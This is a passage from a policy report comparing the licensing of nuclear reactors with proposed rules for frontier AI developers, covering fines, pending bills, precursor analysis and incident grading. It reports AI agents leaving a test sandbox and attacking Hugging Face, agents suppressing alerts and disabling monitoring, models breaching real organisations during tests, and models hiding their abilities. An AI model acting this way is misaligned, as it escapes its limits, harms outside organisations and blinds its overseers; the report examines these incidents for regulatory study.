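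Liability works less well for the largest accidents, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident and secures quick compensation up to the cap. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap doesn't limit the damage itself, but they suggest a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt certified safety practices.

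### The EU's powers and the size of the fines

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

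The power to withdraw a model is the closest existing equivalent to suspending a licence. But the developer needs no permission to release a model in the first place. The power also applies to models on the market, so it would be hard to use against a training run or a model that only the developer's own staff use.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
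| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $70 billion, an unaudited figure from unnamed sources. That is about $133,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about seven and a half minutes of revenue. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. But the EU calculates its maximum from the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue triples in a year, a 3 per cent fine is only 1 per cent of its current revenue.

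Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If a developer gains G by ignoring a limit and has a probability p of paying a fine F, the fine outweighs the gain only when

p × F > G.

If skipping a safeguard saves a developer $50 million and the regulator catches one such breach in four, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter it. At the same detection rate, a $1 million fine would deter the developer only if skipping the safeguard saved less than $250,000. These figures leave out reputational damage, which may matter more to the developer than the fine. They also assume a single violation, although a state might be able to count many in one episode.

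### Enforcement against OpenAI

In an early test of SB 53, which also bars misleading statements about compliance, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the disputed safeguards are meant to stop a model with High cyber ability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI answered that it needed the extra safeguards only when a model combines High cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model had the latter. It had also classed the model as High only as a precaution, stating in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The dispute is therefore over what OpenAI meant by its own sentence. When a statute enforces company policies, developers can use ambiguities in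 those policies as a defence, which gives them a reason to write loosely.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. He had already subpoenaed the company as part of what the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) called a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

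California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so it would have to prove 400 violations to reach $1 million. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, install monitoring and secure its test environments, which could cost the company much more. Such an order could work rather like a licence condition, binding one company to specific safeguards, but the judge would have to write it after the accident and without a regulator's technical staff.

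OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that disclosing such problems increases their legal risk. A rule that gave credit for prompt disclosure would reduce that concern.

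Florida has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The investigation does not establish that any of them broke the law, and the allegations in the two state suits remain unproven.

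All these cases depend on judging whether conduct was reasonable or honest, which can take years. If an operating limit had been in force, the main question about the July attack would have been whether the agents left their sandbox, and OpenAI has already said that they did.

### Bills before Congress in late 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, its lead sponsor, hoped to pass it before the congressional session ended in early January. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

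The US AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop or restrict their models. After an incident, officials could order a proportionate response, such as limiting access or disabling one capability, before ordering a full shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers that include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

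The penalties would be much larger than the states'. At the $70 billion rate, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day. The bill's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day would be about 1 per cent of that, and the $20 million for defying an emergency order would be about 10 per cent. A company might still choose to pay 10 per cent of its revenue to keep the rest, so the order would also need to be enforceable in court.

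The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the developer decide when to use it. Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance the bill in September, but Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software.

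The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, goes further on emergency powers. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the bill would license independent organisations to assess developers. It would not license the developers or their models, so a company could train without permission until an official found imminent danger.

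*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI-driven AI research. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

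The proposals closest to licensing are more restrictive. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna was preparing a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. None of these bills had become law by the end of November. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and they will need either his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

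### Approval before training and release

Under approval regulation, a company must convince a regulator that a product is safe before selling it or, in some schemes, before developing it. The US Food and Drug Administration gained this power over new drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. The maker had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity.

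*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying aircraft types and would apply it to models above a high compute threshold.

1. Before training, the developer submits the model's details, a timetable, a forecast of its abilities and proof of agreed security measures. Training may start only with the regulator's authorisation.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
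3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions of use and the safeguards that must continue after release.

The main argument for requiring prior approval is that a developer usually knows far more about its model than the government does, and it has a strong reason to hand over good evidence if it can't proceed without approval. The review also happens before any harm, which matters when an accident could cost more than any company can pay. Few companies can afford a frontier training run, so the regulator would have few cases to examine.

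*Certified Safe* supports the comparison with aviation by citing the industry's safety record, which at the time was two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010. A collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. The record is still very good by historical standards, but aircraft certification is only one of the reasons for it.

Critics worry that the companies would capture the regulator. Most people who understand frontier models work for their developers, and an agency that depends on them may come to share their view of what is safe. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Existing companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier,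 now wanted it strengthened. It quoted an expert who thought this might help the company keep its lead. A rule can protect both the public and a market leader, so OpenAI's motive doesn't determine whether a stronger law would be good.

Approval could also be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in early July 2026 and began rolling out Astra on 3 September, eight weeks later. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug, more than three times as long as that gap. If the regulator sped up by approving any application it hadn't rejected by a deadline, an overworked office would let dangerous models through.

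Reactor operators recalculate some limits for each load of fuel, and the new values don't need a licence amendment. An AI regulator could reduce the delay in a similar way by licensing a developer, approving its methods for setting limits, and letting it train successive models within those limits. The developer would need new approval only to change its methods or when a model departed from its forecast.

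The scope of the scheme is harder to set. A compute threshold catches some harmless models and misses small dangerous ones, and an approval requirement at release would leave internal use uncovered. *Certified Safe* lists both problems among its main challenges, along with the difficulty of designing reliable experiments. Its requirement for authorisation before training partly addresses internal use, but the regulator would still have to detect developers who use a model internally without permission. The difficulty of designing reliable experiments may be the most serious problem, because if a model can recognise a test, a certificate could give the public more confidence than the evidence supports.

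### Precise rules and broad principles

A licence condition can be a number, such as 2,735 psig, or a general duty to keep the plant safe. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares these approaches for frontier AI. A precise rule makes clear what the developer must do and is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" still applies when the technology changes, but the developer cannot be sure what it requires, and the regulator has to argue each case.

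Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They say this advice rests on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices although their incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that a reader who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

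In 2026, the United States largely lacked the oversight they call for. Developers wrote their own policies, chose their own evaluators and decided when to resume after a pause. If no regulator can reject a developer's interpretation of a principle, the principle is hard to distinguish from a company policy, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests.

The right choice also differs between limits. A regulator could already write precise rules for safeguards it can test directly, such as how quickly a developer can cut off an agent or whether monitoring covers every run. It would be much harder to set a numerical limit on ability in AI research, where even a well-placed evaluator could not tell whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold. For that limit, a general duty and a safety case are more realistic for now.

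Reactor licensing puts general duties in the federal rule and numerical limits in each plant's licence. An AI licence could likewise set numerical limits for each developer, so the legislature would not have to guess numbers for the whole industry.

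## Analysing violations over time

Fines and closer inspection deal with one breach at a time, but some faults become visible only when someone compares many events, most of them harmless, from different plants or companies. The NRC has scored such events since 1979, and the American nuclear industry runs its own organisation to share the lessons. Public collections of AI incidents mostly record reported harms, and AI developers have no shared record of exceeded limits.

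### Scoring a reactor event

A precursor is an event that caused little or no harm but removed some of the barriers against a serious accident. NRC staff check every Licensee Event Report for precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two calculations. For an event the plant had to respond to, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was only unavailable or degraded, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

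| Score | Class of event |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 or more | precursor |
| 10^-4 or more | important precursor |
| 10^-3 or more | significant precursor |

South Texas unit 1 lost its outside power on 24 July 2024. The reactor tripped, and its emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the event's chance of core damage at 4×10^-6, or one in 250,000.

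The analysts treat the loss of power as certain, because it happened, and ask what else would have had to fail. Suppose the chance that all the diesel generators fail is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the steam-driven feedwater pump also fails is 1 in 50, and the chance that nobody restores power in time is 1 in 5. Then

0.001 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4×10^-6.

These three inputs are invented to reproduce the score. The NRC's computer models add up many such sequences for each plant.

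The scores have some odd consequences. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant cut the normal power supply to half its safety equipment. The event scored 6×10^-6, higher than the South Texas event, but did not count as a precursor. For events that a plant must respond to, the NRC raises the cut-off at some plants to exclude routine trips, and Waterford's cut-off is 1.8×10^-5. At Watts Bar, an operator closed the wrong valve while the other cooling train was out for maintenance, so the plant lost a whole safety function for four minutes. The risk was very low because an accident was very unlikely in that time, but the same mistake could have lasted much longer.

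### What the trends can show

Operators issued 165 event reports in 2024. NRC staff analysed 24 of the events and found nine precursors. They added a tenth that was found by an inspection and not covered by any event report. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Their rate showed no statistically significant trend. But failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the last three of those years, matching the record set from 1990 to 1992.

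A count of precursors gives little idea of the total risk. Two events in the decade, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the risk from all 74. On average, each carried nearly 70 times as much risk as one of the other 72. An early NRC study added up such probabilities for 1969 to 1979 and divided by the years of reactor operation to estimate how often to expect severe core damage. Three events, including the Three Mile Island accident, featured prominently in that estimate too.

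Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as evidence that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. This inference is reasonable for the precursors as a whole, but weak for the worst events. If two occur in ten years, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number runs from about 0.2 to 7, so a large change in the underlying rate could go undetected.

Longer records make it easier to analyse violations over time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and that 26 of them scored above 10^-3. A later NRC report found no significant precursor after 2002.

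### The stuck valve of 1977

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the feedwater that carried heat away from its reactor coolant. The coolant expanded, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls coolant pressure, opened and stuck open. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014) describes the event from the viewpoint of the shift supervisor on duty that day.

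At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, coolant was escaping through a stuck valve and the pressure was falling, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the Davis-Besse operators had wrongly interfered with the emergency injection of water, apparently because they relied on the rising level. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one after about 20 minutes.

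The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC both investigated. A senior engineer at the company then warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody sent any out. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before 1979, and Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers. On 28 March 1979, 18 months after the Davis-Besse event, a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the injection, and part of the core melted.

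A review group recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the agency set up its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, which the programme might have helped to prevent.

### INPO and the international exchange

The nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Experts from one company inspect another company's plants, and INPO studies events and tells its members what to check. David Victor, a public policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times that it works because it separates learning from punishment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine an operator, while INPO's reviewers are colleagues who know what to look for. INPO keeps its plant evaluations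 confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking them.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators organises similar reviews in other countries. National authorities also submit reports of significant events, with their causes and lessons, to the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Other members can search these reports. If a relief valve sticks in one country, a plant in another can therefore change its procedures, provided that someone there acts on the report.

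### Corrosion below the leakage limit

There was a second lesson at Davis-Besse in 2002, when all these systems were in place. On 5 March, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped. Beside it they found a cavity through 6.63 inches of steel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and corroded the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold in the rest of the coolant, which it was not designed to do.

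The plant had two relevant limits. One prohibited any leakage through the pressure boundary. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the operator would have had to shut down the plant if anyone had identified such a leak. The other capped leakage of unknown origin, typically at one gallon a minute. This was the limit the crew could check by measurement. In the MIT lecture *Operational Reactor Safety*, Kadak (2008) reports that leakage rose tenfold without reaching it. The *Root Cause Analysis Report* on the event graphs the readings on a scale that ends at 0.4 gallons a minute.

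The measured limit was too coarse to enforce the prohibition. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests in which boric acid solutions corroded steel at about 4 inches a year. Leaks too small for the plant's detection systems to measure directly could cause corrosion at that rate, which would get through the lid in about 20 months.

Kadak also notes that staff were cleaning boron crystals out of the containment air coolers monthly instead of yearly, and eventually had to replace the filters on a radiation monitor every two or three days. They treated these symptoms as maintenance tasks. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept each small departure that does no harm and judge the next one against it.

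The task force concluded that the event was preventable. The operator, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up earlier cases of cracking and corrosion, including a cracked nozzle in France in 1991 and several at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2001. The NRC had wanted the operator to inspect its reactor's nozzles by the end of 2001 and had begun preparing an order to shut the reactor down, but then let it run until 16 February 2002 in return for extra precautions.

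An operator can guard against slow deterioration by limiting how much a value may change, as well as the value itself. The same method would work for minor AI exceedances. If monitors normally record two blocked attempts to leave a sandbox each month, seven or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 220. That should trigger an investigation even if every attempt was blocked. Analysts also have to compare longer periods, because a count that rises by one every few months may never look unusual compared with the previous month.

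### Perez's coding of AI incidents

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI failures. It has collected reports of harms and near harms since 2020, following the example of aviation incident reporting. The OECD also runs an AI incident monitor, which draws on news reports.

Perez used the AI Incident Database to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 snapshot, he used 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, code the other 1,400 separately. The models first removed cases where AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. They then coded what had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible.

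In 972 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing interrupted the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, companies' own decisions accounted for 76, automatic technical cut-offs for only 32, and regulators, courts and infrastructure providers for the rest.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing means of stopping in 340 and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez classed the missing element as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126. The proportions change sharply with the kind of system:

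| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output only | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The last row is the most relevant to frontier training, and it points to missing technology. But Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and only six of the 30 cases of missing technology in that row involved software agents. That is too few to support any estimate for agents in a developer's laboratory.

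The coding also has limits. In about 80 per cent of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. Because most cases had the same answer, they would have agreed in roughly 63 per cent by chance, going by Perez's chance-corrected measure. They agreed on feasibility in only about 60 per cent of cases. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the agentic and physical cases himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed the coding of five. Two models can therefore make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

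The finding about authority also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified deepfakes and other fabricated content spread through platforms as legal gaps because victims lacked an effective remedy across borders. If the main obstacle is instead that nobody can reliably screen such content, many of those cases belong in the technical column.

A database of harms also undercounts successful stops. Suppose operators stop 600 of 1,000 dangerous events before harm occurs. If people report 10 per cent of the stopped events and 80 per cent of the others, the database will contain 60 stops and 320 failures. Operators will appear to stop 16 per cent of dangerous events, when they actually stop 60 per cent. These figures are invented, but Perez acknowledges the bias. His own figure of 80 per cent describes reported incidents, so it should not be used as a failure rate for safeguards.

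### Test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in cases going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests, both involving the same testing partner. The three companies' disclosures came months apart.

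Together, these cases suggest a common cause, although each looks like a configuration mistake on its own. Testers gave models tools and instructions for attacking computers, and relied on a boundary that did not separate practice targets from real ones. Safety training does little to help if the model believes a real company is part of the exercise. If one developer repairs its own environment, the same fault can remain in other developers' environments.

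Nuclear regulators have seen the same thing on a larger scale. The power grid failure of August 2003 led to eight reactor events. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reports that NRC staff analysed all eight within four months of receiving the event reports and used the results in a plan for grid reliability. Each event was itself a precursor, but separate repairs at the plants would not have addressed their shared cause.

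A shared database could have helped only once the developers had discovered their breaches. If Anthropic had noticed an April breach at once and reported it within 15 days, California's normal deadline, other developers could have received a warning by mid-May, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic found its breaches only in July, no database could have warned anyone in May, and the remedy would have been better monitoring.

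Each record would also need to include who built the test environment, who ran it and whether it could reach the internet. A search could then have linked misconfigured tests as soon as a second company reported one, and shown that Meta and Google had the same partner once both had reported. Other developers could not run this search on California's reports, which are confidential, and California's law would probably not have covered most of these breaches.

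Two breaches involving the same testing partner are a reason to investigate, but they do not establish that the partner was at fault. If one firm runs 40 per cent of all outside cyber evaluations, it will be involved in both of two unrelated breaches 16 per cent of the time. An investigator would need to know how many tests the firm ran without trouble and who was responsible for the configuration.

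### Who could run a shared record

Victor proposes that the largest American developers create their own version of INPO, starting with a few firms and expanding later. He sees embedded evaluators as a step towards it but thinks they are not independent enough. Staffing would be difficult because AI companies, unlike INPO's members, do not want to lend key employees to a body where rivals might learn their secrets. Victor would instead hire engineers permanently and pay them well.

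Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, by the organisational researcher Akhil Bhardwaj, makes a similar case for incident reporting and peer review. Bhardwaj takes seriously the objection that an AI consortium could turn into a cartel or a public relations exercise, so he wants the state to back it with mandatory reporting and outside verification. The nuclear record supports him. INPO shares lessons with companies that must hold an NRC licence, and the NRC can shut them down. Without such a regulator, an AI consortium would have little power over a member that stopped sending reports, or over a developer that never joined.

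### Ten runs in 122

Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2 per cent. Because there were so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is wide, at about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards. Such behaviour was fairly common under those conditions, but the result is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would misbehave with the safeguards on.

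Even under identical conditions, a small sample makes improvement hard to detect. If a later model took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 122 runs, the rate would have fallen from 8.2 to 3.3 per cent, but the difference could still be due to chance. Testers would need about 535 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent probability of detecting a fall from 8.2 to 4.1 per cent.

Records from real use usually lack a denominator, such as the number of hours agents worked. If a developer logs 20 exceedances in one quarter and 30 in the next, while its agents' working hours rise from 1 million to 3 million, the rate falls from 20 to 10 per million agent-hours even though the total rises. A regulator needs the rate to judge whether the safeguards are improving, and the total to know how many chances there were for something to go badly wrong.

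The best denominator depends on the limit: agent-hours for unwanted actions, the number of evaluations for misconfigured tests, and the number of tests due for missed surveillance. Developers would have to report these numbers regularly, including in quarters with no exceedances. Otherwise, a company that used its models ten times as much as its rivals would look careless just because it used them more.

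### Events missing from the record

Inspectors found one of the ten reactor precursors of 2024, a diesel generator failure at Waterford that had no event report. Analysts can also miss events already in their records. An NRC paper on serious events describes one at a Missouri hospital in fiscal year 2023 that staff did not identify in the agency's database until July 2025. The NRC attributed the delay to an oversight by staff and arranged more frequent reviews.

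An AI regulator could estimate how much it was missing by comparing two independent sources. Suppose developers report 40 exceedances in a year, embedded evaluators and outside victims find 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The developers caught 8 of the 20 that others found, or 40 per cent. If that share holds generally, the total is

40 × 20 / 8 = 100,

of which the two lists together contain 52. The method assumes that the sources find events independently. If both tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

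Better reporting will at first increase the number of recorded exceedances. A developer that installs new monitors may log five times as many with no change in its agents' behaviour. Regulators should therefore record when a developer changes its monitoring and avoid penalising a rise that follows, because penalties would encourage companies to leave the monitors off.

### Scoring AI events without an accident model

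The NRC can score a precursor because it has a model of each plant and a single end state, core damage. No such model exists for AI, and the possible end states range from a destroyed database to a loss of control, so a score such as 4×10^-6 would imply precision that the analysis doesn't have.

Reactor analysts also began with rough tools. According to Reyes, the NRC's first precursor analyses in the early 1980s used simplified event trees, which are diagrams of what happens if each safeguard works or fails. By 2004, the NRC's standard models captured 80 to 85 per cent of the core-damage frequency in the operators' more detailed models. However, the analysts could already build on a full reactor risk study from 1975.

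A regulator can grade events without probabilities by counting the safeguards that remained. The IAEA's seven-level event scale does something like this for events that release no radiation. An illustrative version for AI might be:

| Grade | Remaining protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two or more independent safeguards | permissions block a forbidden action, with the sandbox and monitoring still working |
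| 2 | one safeguard | an agent leaves its sandbox, and an automatic cut-off stops it before it reaches another system |
| 3 | none under the developer's control | an agent enters another organisation's systems, and the victim stops it |
| 4 | none, and serious harm follows | an agent disables a hospital's records |

The attack on Hugging Face would be grade 3, even though nobody was hurt. Two safeguards that share a weakness should count as one. The regulator would also have to consider the model's abilities, because the same escape is more serious when the model can write exploits for hardened systems.

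Investigators could measure some probabilities by replaying an event. They could use the saved weights and settings to run the same model a few hundred times in a sealed copy of the environment, and count how often it went further than it had the first time. This works for one stage of a sequence, such as whether an escaped agent goes on to steal passwords. It cannot establish very low probabilities, because testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a million.

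## Where the comparison with a reactor holds and where it fails

Most public arguments about nuclear lessons for AI concern bombs, but operating limits come from nuclear power stations. The rules for weapons and the rules for power stations have different aims and give officials different powers.

| | Reactor safety rules | Safeguards against weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | prevent accidents | detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons |
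| Who must comply | the company that holds the licence | the state |
| What inspectors check | equipment, tests, procedures and records | declared material and facilities, and signs of undeclared ones |
| Who acts on a breach | a national regulator, which can shut the plant | other states, usually through the UN Security Council |
| Nearest AI proposal | a licence with operating limits | a treaty on chips and training runs, or an "IAEA for AI" |

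The IAEA works on both reactor safety and weapons safeguards, which adds to the confusion between them. It publishes safety standards for reactors, but national regulators enforce the rules. Its safeguards inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons.

### What the critics reject

In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear weapons require special materials and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, so they think IAEA-style verification would fail. They prefer a model like the FDA's, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. That model is closer to reactor licensing than to IAEA inspection, so their objection mostly doesn't apply to domestic operating limits. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence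 of a catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence of dangerous abilities has become much stronger since then, although no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe.

A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, translated into Russian in Minval Politika, adds that states built nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies build AI for profit and sell it to almost every industry. The point about ownership is weaker for power stations, because private companies own most American reactors and the NRC has regulated them for half a century. The breadth of AI's uses is a more serious difference. One licence could not cover every hospital, bank and army that uses a model, though it could cover the few companies that train the largest models.

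*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on international institutions raise many doubts about copying the IAEA. Those on domestic regulation are "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on methods proven in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They recommend setting acceptable risk levels in advance, requiring developers to show that they meet them, and giving one outside body a clear mandate to oversee developers.

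This optimism is weaker evidence than one might expect from the figure of 43. Only a small, fairly recent group of the works deals with domestic safety, and Hatz included only works that draw on a nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison is useless were less likely to qualify. Hatz mainly argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because working out why a nuclear rule would not suit AI is also instructive.

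### Setting a limit without an accident model

Reactor engineers can now derive limits from well-tested physics and a detailed accident analysis. Their predecessors often could not. In 1950, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, used a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor that should be kept free of residents:

R = 0.01 √P

where R is the radius in miles and P the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 1,000-kilowatt research reactor needed about a third of a mile. A modern plant producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need 17 miles, which would rule out most sites near the cities that use the electricity. The commission later accepted containment buildings in place of much of this distance. Power served as a rough measure of danger, much as training computation does now, until engineers had a safeguard they could test.

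The commission's first major accident study, in 1957, estimated that a worst case could kill 3,400 people. Experts' guesses at the chance of a major accident ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor each year. Dozens of power reactors were running in the United States before anyone published a full calculation of that probability in 1975.

Regulators also set the limit on fuel cladding temperature during a loss of coolant before the science was settled. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water escaped through the broken pipe instead of reaching the simulated core. Nobody knew whether a full-sized reactor would behave the same way. After long public hearings, the commission set a maximum of 2,200°F in 1973 and required operators to use pessimistic assumptions when calculating how hot the cladding would get, such as 20 per cent more heat from radioactive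 decay than the standard figure. The NRC did not allow realistic calculations with a stated uncertainty until 1988, after many more experiments.

An AI regulator could work the same way, starting with cautious limits and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. But early reactor engineers had large advantages. They could heat cladding in a laboratory until it failed, and they knew that a core holds a finite amount of radioactive material, which capped the possible release even when they could not estimate how likely a release was. Nobody can set a similar cap on the harm from an AI model, so a regulator who assumed the worst about every unknown might have to forbid nearly everything.

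Understanding the physics well does not guarantee a good limit either. Engineers understood the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan well, but the owner had prepared the site for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. The tsunami in March 2011 was around 14 metres high, and three cores melted. The owner had misjudged a hazard outside the reactors. Most of the uncertainty about AI is also about the world outside the model: who will misuse it, which systems it will reach and how well people will defend them.

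Limits on a developer's procedures depend less on such forecasts. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit. But a regulator still needs some theory of the danger to say how much monitoring is enough.

### Copies of the weights

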